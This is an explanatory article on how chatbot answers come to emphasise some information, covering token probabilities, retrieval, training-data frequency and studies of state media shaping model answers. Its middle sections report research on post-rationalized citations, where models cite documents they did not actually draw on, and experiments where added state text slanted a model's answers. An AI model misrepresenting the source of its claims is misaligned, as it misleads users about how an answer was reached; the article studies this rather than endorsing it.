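# Can the Weighting of Information in a Chatbot's Answers Be Inspected?

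## What does it mean for a chatbot to give weight to information?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Each answer puts some claims first, plays others down and leaves out most of what the model could have stated. Researchers have tried to find out how this selection happens by measuring what each source contributes to an answer, tracing answers back to training documents, and asking the model itself.

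Suppose someone asks whether coffee is good for the heart. One answer might open with the finding that two or three cups a day are linked to a lower risk of heart disease, and mention only in its last line that very heavy drinking may carry a higher risk. Another might open with the risk to very heavy drinkers and then add that moderate amounts look safe. Both would be accurate. *The Role of Xenobiotic Caffeine on Cardiovascular Health*, a medical review, describes a study that followed 449,563 people for about twelve and a half years and found the lowest cardiovascular risk among those who drank two to three cups a day. The more cautious answer could draw on UK Biobank, a large British health study in which, according to *Overview of Caffeine Effects on Human Health and Emerging Delivery Strategies*, people who drank more than six cups a day were 22 percent more likely to develop cardiovascular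 disease than people who drank one or two.

Newer research has not made either answer false. *Impact of Coffee Consumption on Cardiovascular Health* (Mendoza, Sulague and colleagues, 2023) linked regular coffee drinking to lower rates of high blood pressure and heart failure, but found inconsistent results for coronary heart disease. *Coffee and the Risk of Atrial Fibrillation* (Rezkalla and Kloner, 2026) concluded that moderate coffee drinking is safe and may reduce some irregular heart rhythms, while energy drinks with large doses of caffeine may do harm. The reassuring opening probably suits most people who would ask, but it is still a choice determined by something in the system.

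### How an answer is produced

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The model gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then repeats the calculation on the longer text. The pick is partly random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time, and could produce both coffee answers.

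Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, the log-probability. A token that is certain has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have increasingly negative ones. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for developers, the model GPT-4o mini had to file a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra under one of four news categories. "Art" received a log-probability of about −0.028, which is a probability of 97 percent, and "Sports" received −4.28, or 1.4 percent. Logarithms are convenient because they add where probabilities multiply, so the score of a whole answer is a sum over its tokens:

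log P(answer | context) = log p(token 1 | context) + log p(token 2 | context, token 1) + …

The context is all the text available to the model as it answers. If an answer had only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability would be their product, 0.36, and its log-probability would be about −1.02. The formula also shows why the opening of an answer matters so much. Once the model has written a first sentence about heavy drinkers, the probability of every later token depends on that sentence too.

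The probabilities come from training, and each stage can shift what an answer emphasises. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model practises predicting the next piece of text across a huge collection. Claims and phrasings that are common in the collection can become more probable in answers, so the way people usually write about coffee may affect what the model emphasises about it. Developers then use example answers and ratings to turn the text predictor into an assistant, a stage called post-training. If the raters like answers that open with a warning, warnings can appear earlier in answers on many topics, including coffee.

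When the chatbot is in use, the model reads the provider's standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6 offers developers a sample instruction to lead with the conclusion, keep any material caveat and omit secondary detail. Under that instruction, whether the answer includes the six-cups-a-day finding depends on whether the model treats it as a material caveat or as secondary detail. A system prompt can also correct what training alone would produce. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, noted in April 2026 that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had included a line saying Donald Trump was the current US president. By his account, the model would have denied this without the line, partly because of where its training data ended. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which has a later training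 cut-off.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they search the web or a document collection and add what they find to the context before the model answers. A search that returns the UK Biobank result but misses the larger cohort makes the cautious opening more likely, unless the model can supply the reassuring finding from its parametric knowledge (what it can state from training alone). The user's wording is also part of the context, so asking whether coffee is *bad* for the heart changes the input. All of these influences end up in the same token probabilities, so a reader can't tell from the finished answer which one determined its first sentence.

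### Emphasis, causal influence and evidential weight

In everyday speech, "giving weight" to a source can mean several things, and the coffee question shows why they need separate names.

Readers can see a chatbot's emphasis in the text of its answer, from which claims it includes, puts first and gives most room. They can't see causal influence, which is how much the answer would change if a source were removed or altered. Researchers call comparing the answer with and without a source a leave-one-out test. As an invented example, suppose the context contains both the large cohort study and the UK Biobank result, and the model gives its opening sentence about two or three cups a probability of 0.36. Without the cohort study, the probability is 0.30, a fall of only 0.18 in log-probability, because the model could produce much the same sentence from training. The closing remark about heavy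 drinkers has a probability of 0.20 with the UK Biobank document and 0.02 without it, a fall of 2.3 in log-probability. The claim with the most emphasis therefore depended little on its document, while the closing remark depended heavily on one.

Evidential weight is how much a source *ought* to count, given its reliability and relevance. This is a question about medicine that no measurement of the model can answer. *Health Benefits of Coffee Consumption for Cancer and Other Diseases* mentions a report on people with grade 2–3 hypertension (more serious high blood pressure), in which those who drank two or more cups a day had about twice the mortality of those who drank no coffee. This result deserves a prominent place in an answer to a reader with that condition, even though other studies are reassuring, but it matters much less for a healthy reader. In another example, *Coffee consumption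 is not associated with increased risk of atrial fibrillation* cites trials in which caffeine raised systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) by about 8 points within three hours, and other research that found no effect from one to four months of coffee drinking. An answer that led with the short-term rise would be accurate but a poor guide to the effects of drinking coffee every day.

Conversely, a coffee seller's blog post that happens to rank well in a search might have a large causal influence on an answer but deserve almost none. A high token probability doesn't show that the evidence is good, either. OpenAI points out in its guide to log-probabilities that they measure how certain the model's output is, which is separate from whether it is correct.

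Engineers also call a model's parameters its "weights", which can be confused with the weight a chatbot gives to information. OpenAI describes the parameters as large sets of numbers that training adjusts slightly as the model learns, along with code that interprets them. They contain no entry for how much a particular source counts, whether the cohort study or UK Biobank. Each training document changes a great many parameters by small amounts, and other documents change the same parameters before and after it. OpenAI says elsewhere that its models "don't store data like a database".

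The company also claims that its models keep no copies of their training data. But the same help page mentions removing duplicates to reduce the risk of repeating training data, which suggests that repetition can happen. Even a model that could recite an article word for word would hold no record of how much the article had influenced a given answer. The search software may well score the documents it retrieves, but those scores rate how well a document fits the query, and the model may then use the document a lot or a little. Models have fairly stable priorities when they summarise, so their emphasis is not arbitrary even without a stored list. Anyone who wants to know a source's influence has to work it out by experiment or estimate it.

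### Support and use

Even if the coffee answer links to the cohort study, the claim may not have come from that study. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual name for answering with retrieved documents. A citation is correct if the cited source supports the claim, but it is faithful only if the source was also among the documents retrieved and causally affected the claim.

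Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model might take the answer from that document and cite it, or it might produce "Berlin" from training and then cite the document because it agrees. Both processes give the same answer with the same citation. Wallat and colleagues call the second one post-rationalization. It can also produce visibly wrong citations, as when the model cites a page about Berlin's night-life because the word "Berlin" appears there.

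This hardly matters for questions about capitals, but van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, raise the case of a medical system that answers a question about drug interactions from its training and then cites a document that confirms the answer. The citation is correct but misrepresents how the system reached its answer. They argue that researchers cannot detect this from the output alone and have to examine the model's internal computation. That seems right for a single answer, though changing the input and running the model again can still produce useful evidence.

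Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, which the company Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. They took short phrases from the model's answers, pasted them into other documents in the context and asked again. The model cited the altered document for the pasted phrase in 12 percent of cases when the document was chosen at random, and in 57 percent when it was one the model had rated relevant but never cited.

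In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one run the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of its answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still in the context. This happened with 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and with about 3 percent on a set based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and found no clear improvement.

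The 57 percent figure is hard to compare with these figures because the experiments used different models and counted cases differently. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every case and checked what happened without the pasted words. Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but their test measures how easily a few copied words can draw a citation away from the passage that supports the claim. The share of untampered citations that point to a source the model didn't use could be higher or lower. Neither experiment included the models behind today's most popular chatbots.

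### Who can see what

How well anyone can answer these questions depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits (2024)* uses terms from software testing for three levels of access. With black-box access, a person can write inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's inner workings, such as token probabilities. White-box access includes the model's parameters and internal activity.

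Sources differ on whether white-box access includes training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, include it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves it out. The difference matters here because parameters are enough to study how a supplied document affects an answer, but tracing a claim back to pretraining also requires the training documents.

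| Who | What they have | What they could do with the coffee answer |
|---|---|---|
| A user | The answer and its citations | Ask again, reword the question, read the cited pages |
| A company running a service on another firm's model | Also its own instructions, logs and retrieved documents | Remove a study and rerun the question |
| The model's provider | Also the parameters, the full system prompt and the training data | Change any input, measure the shift in probability, search the training data |
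| An outside researcher, on a model with public parameters | Parameters and internal activity, but often no training data | Measure the shift in probability and look inside the model |
| An outside researcher, on a model with public training data too | The documents as well | Look for the claims about coffee that the model learned from |

Outsiders have only inconsistent access to token probabilities from the large commercial models. OpenAI's guide shows developers how to get them from GPT-4o, but OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page now warns that support for such settings varies, particularly for newer reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, though the thread also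 includes a report of getting some from GPT-5.1.

Standing instructions are partly public. Anthropic publishes the core system prompt for its consumer apps, most recently in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Willison has pointed out that the published text omits the descriptions of the model's tools. In September 2026 he asked Claude about a passage he could not find in the published prompt, and the reply listed other unpublished blocks, including guidelines for web search and citation. The model's own account should be treated with some caution, but such instructions would directly affect which sources an answer uses and how it presents them.

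Outsiders learn least about training data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists broad categories: public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It does not identify individual documents, so a reader cannot use it to find out which articles about coffee a model learned from.

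## How does the frequency of a claim in training data affect what a model says?

During pretraining, a language model is penalized for each token it predicts. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty over all the training data, which pushes its probabilities towards the proportions in that data.

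### From proportions to probabilities

An invented example shows why. Suppose a collection contains many comparable passages about coffee, and at a certain point each one states either claim X, that moderate drinking looks safe, or claim Y, that heavy drinking carries a risk. X appears in 80 percent of the passages and Y in 20 percent. To keep the sums simple, treat each claim as a single token. If the model gives X a probability of q, and therefore gives Y a probability of 1 − q, its average penalty is:

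average penalty = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.8/q equals 0.2/(1 − q), so q = 0.8. The average penalty there is 0.50. An even split, q = 0.5, would give 0.69, and an overconfident q = 0.99 would give 0.93, because the penalty on passages that state Y would be so large. The ideal predictor therefore reproduces the 80/20 split, regardless of whether X is true or how good the evidence for it is.

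The model only has to match the proportions among passages that look alike up to the point where the claim appears. If medical reviews usually state Y and lifestyle articles usually state X, a model can learn both patterns, and the style of the user's question then affects which one it follows.

A chatbot doesn't have to answer in these proportions, though. The software that picks each token has a setting called temperature, which controls how random the pick is. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, and rescaling raises X's share from 80 percent to about 94 percent. Developers can also have the software always pick the most likely token, so that every answer states X.

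| Passages that state X | Answers that state X at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | Always taking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |

A claim can be more prominent in a model's answers than in its training data. For example, a claim that appears in just over half of the passages on a topic could open every answer.

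Real models only approximate the ideal predictor. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how closely by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. In the main experiment, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that simply matched the proportions would give the correct solution half the probability. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct ones received between 44 and 49 percent, and most of the shortfall came from a difference in length between the solutions. When Krestnikov raised the share of solutions that followed the false rule to 60 percent, the smallest model rated the false solution as likelier in 72 percent of pairs. At 80 percent, it did so in 90 percent of pairs. A model that matched the proportions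 perfectly would have favoured the majority solution in every pair, so these models followed frequency with considerable noise.

The results changed when the errors were random. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability, even though it had seen as many wrong solutions as right ones. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one would have received 20 percent if the model had matched the training data exactly, but it received 36 percent (31 percent when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length). This may be partly because a correct method, unlike a random error, carries over from one problem to the next. Krestnikov tried to confirm a related idea, that models drop errors that take more information to store, but withdrew it when the effect disappeared under better measurements.

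These models were tiny and the text was mostly synthetic mathematics, so the results are weak evidence about commercial chatbots. They do suggest that a model's answers should match the proportions of claims in its training data most closely when the false claims are consistent with each other, since scattered mistakes may have less influence than their frequency implies. Consistent falsehoods are a concern with sources such as state media, which repeat one line across many outlets.

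### Frequent facts and correct recall

Most of the evidence from larger models concerns facts with a single right answer. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) linked a model's accuracy on a question to the number of pretraining documents relevant to it. Later researchers have been able to track this relationship over the course of training because a few developers now publish both their training data and their checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training).

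Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Dolma, the mainly English collection of text it was trained on. They took 1,197 facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and wrote a question for each in 12 languages. To estimate how often each fact appeared in the training data, they counted the documents that contained both of its names, such as "France" and "Paris". They then tested dozens of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and marked an answer correct if it contained the expected name.

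At the last checkpoint, after about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and its chance of correct recall was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Going from 10 documents to 100 therefore helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The correlation was weak in the earliest checkpoints but had reached 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens. English accuracy rose to roughly 80 percent after 209 billion tokens and then barely improved.

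A correlation that strong suggests that a fact's document count could be used to predict whether the model knows it. Liu and colleagues tested this by choosing the best cut-off for each language and predicting that the model would recall every fact above it. The predictions were right for 60 to 84 percent of facts, depending on the language. In English, where the cut-off was 108 documents, they were 82 percent accurate, only slightly better than the 80 percent or so that someone would get by ignoring the counts and always guessing that the model was correct. Nearly all of the mistakes in English, about 200, were facts above the cut-off that the model got wrong.

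The mistakes were the opposite in Korean. The model recalled almost every fact above the cut-off of 402 documents, but it also recalled 238 facts below it. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, meaning that the fact appeared often enough in English for the model to recall it in a language where it was rare. The transfer was limited, and it worked best for relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on.

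*NanoKnow* (2026) found a similar pattern in different data. It sorted questions by how often their answers appear in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and used them to test nanochat, a set of small open models trained on that collection. Without any documents in their context, the models were more than twice as accurate on questions with common answers as on those with rare ones. Accuracy still generally rose with answer frequency when the context included a relevant document.

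These studies observe a correlation in existing data without changing the data to test its effect. Common facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons, such as writers explaining them more clearly. Liu and colleagues note that establishing the causes would require controlled changes to the training data.

### Estimating frequency from inside a model

Few developers publish their training data, so it would be useful if outsiders could recover the frequencies from a finished model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a very rough way to do this.

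Their method relies on how models process facts. Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers (a vector), which the model transforms in many steps. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", it has to get from a vector for Miles Davis to one that produces "trumpet". The steps are complicated, but for some kinds of fact a much simpler formula gives nearly the same result:

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the vector for the subject (Miles Davis), and o is the vector that produces the object (trumpet). W is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers, and both stay the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples for each of two dozen relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. They tested the formula by using it to edit the subject's vector, for example so that the model would complete the sentence about Miles Davis with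 "guitar". Each relation's score was the share of edits that worked.

The score rose with how often a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). In OLMo-7B, relations generally scored above 90 percent once their subject-object pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The figure was about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older open model of similar size, and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. Whether the OLMo models reached the figure early or late in training made no difference.

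These thresholds apply to a tidy internal structure that a model doesn't need in order to state a fact correctly. After seeing a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, although the stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training data and the formula worked for only 44 percent of edits.

Merullo and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict how often a name appeared in the language model's training data from how well the formula worked for that name. They tested it on relations they had not used to train it. About 70 percent of its predictions for the objects fell within a factor of ten of the true count. Predictions based only on the language model's token probabilities and accuracy were hardly better than guessing, so the internal measurements added information. The method also partly carried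 over to a language model with different training data. After the researchers fitted it to OLMo, 65 percent of its predictions for GPT-J's object counts were within a factor of ten, compared with 31 percent for a guess based on the average. When they fitted it to GPT-J and tested it on OLMo, the figures were 49 and 41 percent.

Individual estimates could be far off. The name "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The method estimated 5,826 times when the researchers asked about Prince William's mother and 131 when they asked about Prince Harry's.

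These estimates aren't enough to explain why a chatbot stresses one finding about coffee. In the invented example, claim X was four times as common as claim Y, but an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction can't show which was more common. The method also worked much better for single names than for pairs, where it was barely more accurate than a guess based on the average. Estimating how often a claim appears is harder still, because "coffee" and "heart disease" appear together in passages that report a benefit and in passages that report a harm.

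### Why raw counts mislead

The effect of a claim on what a model says depends on the claim's effective frequency, meaning how often it appeared during training in a form the model could learn from. Even a researcher with the complete training data can't measure this simply by searching for the claim and counting the results.

Developers change how often claims appear in the data before training starts. They typically remove duplicate pages and filter out text they judge to be low quality, and they may train on favoured sources several times. Suppose a web crawl contains 800 pages that state claim X and 200 that state claim Y, but 700 of the pages for X are copies of one press release. Removing duplicates leaves 101 pages for X. If half of the pages for Y come from a collection of medical reviews that the developer uses three times, Y appears 400 times in training. The 80/20 majority for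 X in the crawl has become a roughly 80/20 majority for Y. A model may learn less from the third pass over a text than from the first, but the example shows how far a count of web pages could be from the frequencies in training.

The timing of a claim's appearances in training may also matter. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Chang and colleagues, which found that models forget facts during pretraining unless they encounter them again soon enough. Ten mentions close together might therefore have less lasting effect than ten spread throughout training.

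Varied wording can make a model state the less common claim. Suppose that 80 percent of passages still state claim X, but in five equally common ways that each begin with a different word, while the other 20 percent all state Y in the same sentence. Each version of X then has a probability of 0.16 and Y has 0.20, so software that always takes the most likely token will produce Y every time. Krestnikov found the same effect when measuring the models' preferences. In the experiment where the correct solution had 59 percent of the probability, it beat a single wrong solution in 87 percent of comparisons, because the many possible errors divided the remaining probability.

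A search can also count the wrong passages. Li and colleagues measured how strongly the training data connected particular foods and clothes with particular cultures, but a document that contains both "Japan" and "kimono" may mention Japan only in a long list of countries. They therefore counted only documents that mentioned the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, or that fell somewhat short of this but had the two terms within two sentences of each other. Liu and colleagues could not fully separate the counts for English and French because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in both languages. As the Korean results show, a search in one language can also find few matches when there are many in another.

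Finally, a model may learn more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases and trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases. The training text also included definitions linking each alias to a famous person, and every definition began with one of two random strings of characters. Definitions that began with one string always agreed with the questions and answers, while those that began with the other never did, so the strings worked like the names of a reliable and an unreliable source.

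The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. In tests, the model answered more accurately about aliases whose definitions carried the reliable string. Both sets of definitions had appeared equally often in training, and all of them were correct, so the difference must have come from how reliable each string had been earlier. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs. It grew with model size and became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

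If the same thing happens in ordinary pretraining, a sentence in the style of a medical journal could change a model more than the same sentence on a forum, and the model's probabilities would reflect the strength of the evidence a little more closely. This is less certain because, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that carried a completely new string than with those that carried the reliable string, and they could not explain why. Real web pages also rarely signal their reliability as clearly as a string that appears only with true definitions or only with false ones.

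### Recall and emphasis

The studies of fact recall measure whether a model can produce a fact when a question calls for it. To answer the coffee question, a model must also choose among many facts, all of which it may be able to recall. It could reliably recall both the benefit of moderate drinking and the risk of heavy drinking, for example, and still open every answer with the same one. Researchers have much less evidence on how frequency affects this choice.

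Li and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because they compared a model's open-ended text with its training data. They had OLMo-7B complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. Most completions named generic items that would fit almost anyone. Generic foods such as chicken and rice made up only 4 percent of the different foods the model produced but 79 percent of the responses. Generic clothing such as jeans and shirts made up 91 percent of the clothing responses. Foods strongly linked to the culture in the training data made up about 4 percent of responses on average, but 42 percent for Mexico.

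Frequency explains part of this. Nearly all of the generic clothing terms appeared at least 1,000 times more often in the training data than the culture-specific ones, and the larger this gap was for a term, the more cultures the model used it for (a correlation of about 0.55). The model had learned what a kimono was and could associate it with Japan, but it usually produced very common words instead. The same might happen with medical advice, because "drink in moderation" fits far more questions than a finding about severe hypertension does. However, OLMo-7B was a pretrained model completing short sentences, and an assistant has had further training on how to answer.

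*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is a much larger test that includes current assistants but has weaker information about frequency. Parikh asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a vegetable, and also just to pick a word. Each model answered each prompt eight times. The models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time when asked for a tree and "carrot" 92 percent of the time when asked for a vegetable. When Parikh let the models reply at any length, oak still came first in 95 percent of replies, so the one-word format did not cause this agreement, at least for categories like these.

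Parikh compared the models' answers with a general list of word frequencies and found that the top answer was also the most common word among the answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in general text, but the models named it in only 4 of 828 answers. The top answer averaged 63 percent of responses, but would have averaged 12 percent if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency.

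This rules out the idea that models just repeat common words, but it doesn't test proportion-matching as derived above. Proportion-matching depends on how often writers name carrots when they need an example of a vegetable, which a general word list doesn't measure. "Potato" is common largely because people write about cooking and eating potatoes. Parikh also examined several open models before any post-training and found that they already ranked the popular answer first among the leading candidates in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. So pretraining seems to have determined much of the ranking, quite possibly through how often people use each word as an example. Later training then made the models give the top answer far more often.

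For 20 of the categories, Parikh had older survey data from American students, which gives a rough check on how far models exaggerate. On average, 36 percent of the students gave the most popular first answer in a category, while the models' most popular answer made up 69 percent of their answers. Oranges were the first fruit to come to mind for 14 percent of the students, but the models named them in only 3 of 828 answers. The comparison is loose because the students listed as many examples as they could while the models gave one, but it fits the pattern in which a word that people use modestly more often than the alternatives becomes nearly the only answer a chatbot gives.

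One-word answers are very different from an explanation of the evidence on coffee. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, examined how many of the valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning a model gives, and found that leading models often repeat a small standard set. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) examined the claims in free-text answers on 155 topics. Every system it tested produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search, though the range has generally widened over time.

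Neither result shows that the surviving claims are the most frequent ones in the training data, and work on summaries has found that a topic's frequency in a genre does not by itself predict the place a model gives it. To test this directly, a researcher could count how often the training documents lead with each finding about coffee, ask the model the question a few hundred times, and compare the two orders. Open collections such as Dolma make this possible, but the researcher would have to count each claim in all its wordings, which is much harder than counting documents that mention both France and Paris.

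## Does a slanted training corpus produce slanted answers?

If a model's probabilities follow the proportions in its training data, whoever writes most of the text on a subject can influence the model's answers without contacting the company that trains it. State media are a good place to look for this effect, because some governments control most of what outlets in their language publish about politics. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most complete attempt so far to trace such a slant from a training corpus to a chatbot's answers. It contains six studies, five of them about China.

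### State text in the corpus and in the models

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. They compared its roughly 189 million Chinese documents with news articles scripted by the Chinese state and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party app for news and political study. They counted the five-word sequences that two documents shared, which let them recognise a state text even when an unrelated website had reposted it. They found that about 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia.

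A share of 1.64 percent can still matter, because a model matches proportions among similar passages. For a question about Xi Jinping, the relevant figure is the state's share of text about Xi Jinping. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports match rates from 3.28 to 23.98 percent for documents containing political keywords of this kind, depending on the keyword.

Counting by website gives a much lower figure. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Li, Haider and colleagues searched FineWeb-2, another public training collection, for pages from the websites of known state outlets, and found that these made up only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages. The two counts used different collections and different definitions of state media, but the reposting of state media text on other websites probably explains part of the gap. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the *Nature*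 paper, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and ordinary webpages until it looks like part of the general information environment.

State media supply a far larger share of pages in some languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones, and in both languages roughly three-fifths of those pages came from controlled outlets, meaning those without editorial independence. The balance between controlled and independent state outlets can also change without any government publishing more. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of state media pages in English web crawls rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The share rose sharply at the end of that period, mainly because independent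 public broadcasters blocked the crawlers. Controlled and independent state media together still made up only about 0.2 percent of English pages in 2025.

A company might filter state media out before training, so the second study looked for traces of it in commercial models. Waight and colleagues used a statistical method to pick out 20-word phrases that distinguish state-coordinated text from other Chinese text. They gave the first half of each phrase to GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus and asked for the rest. A completion counted if it needed fewer than about four single-character changes for every ten characters to match the original, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion website. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases from general Chinese web text.

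This is good evidence that such phrases appeared many times in the models' training data. It is weaker evidence about their source, since foreign newspapers and critics of the government also quote official slogans. It also doesn't show that the phrases affected any answer.

### Changing the training data

In the third study, Waight and colleagues changed the training data of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose it because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media, according to a Fortune report by Osmonbekov (2026). They gave separate copies of the model further pretraining on scripted state news, on other news from state-controlled outlets, or on a random sample of Chinese documents from CulturaX. Then they asked each copy about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer was more favourable than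 the original model's. If the further pretraining made no difference, the copy's answer would be judged more favourable 50 percent of the time.

After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80 percent of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese. Some answers reversed completely. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was and that power was concentrated in the central government. After training on 64,000 scripted documents, the model answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy".

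The other two corpora help show what caused the change. If the model had been trained only on scripted news, its new answers might have come from the disruption of any further training, from better Chinese, or from the way Chinese websites in general write about China. Training on the random sample from CulturaX would produce all of these effects too. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that the random sample did make the answers more favourable, so not all of the shift towards Beijing came from scripted content. But scripted news had a larger effect than other state-controlled news, which had a larger effect than the random sample. Neither extra training nor extra Chinese can explain that order. At the average rate for CulturaX, the random sample's 6,400 documents would include about 105 that match state-coordinated media, so the comparison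 may slightly understate the effect of scripted news.

The three corpora probably also differ in subject. Scripted news is likely to mention leaders and Party institutions much more often than a random webpage does, so the model may have changed more partly because more of its training text covered the topics the researchers later asked about. A stricter comparison would have used independent reporting on the same leaders and institutions, which none of the three corpora provided.

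The experiment also differs from ordinary pretraining in when the documents were added. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science website Good Authority, the researchers point out that the result needs cautious reading because recently added documents tend to influence a model more. In a commercial model, the same 6,400 documents would be scattered among billions of others. The result shows that state text can cause the shift, but not how much of the shift in any commercial model comes from state text. Because the experiment only added documents, it also didn't test the effect of censorship, the other half of media control, which keeps criticism off the web.

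### Chinese and English answers

The added documents had a stronger effect on answers in Chinese than in English. Answers in other languages also shifted, most in languages that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they should also describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with 828 questions about leaders, countries and institutions in six countries, each asked in both languages. Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. For questions about China, they found the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons.

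For questions about the other countries, *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports a figure of 52.8 percent, which is close to chance. If the model were more polite in Chinese, or if translation made answers sound warmer, the same gap should have appeared for every country, so such explanations are unlikely. However, the companion website says the pattern extends to questions about Russia and North Korea, perhaps because Chinese media cover those governments sympathetically.

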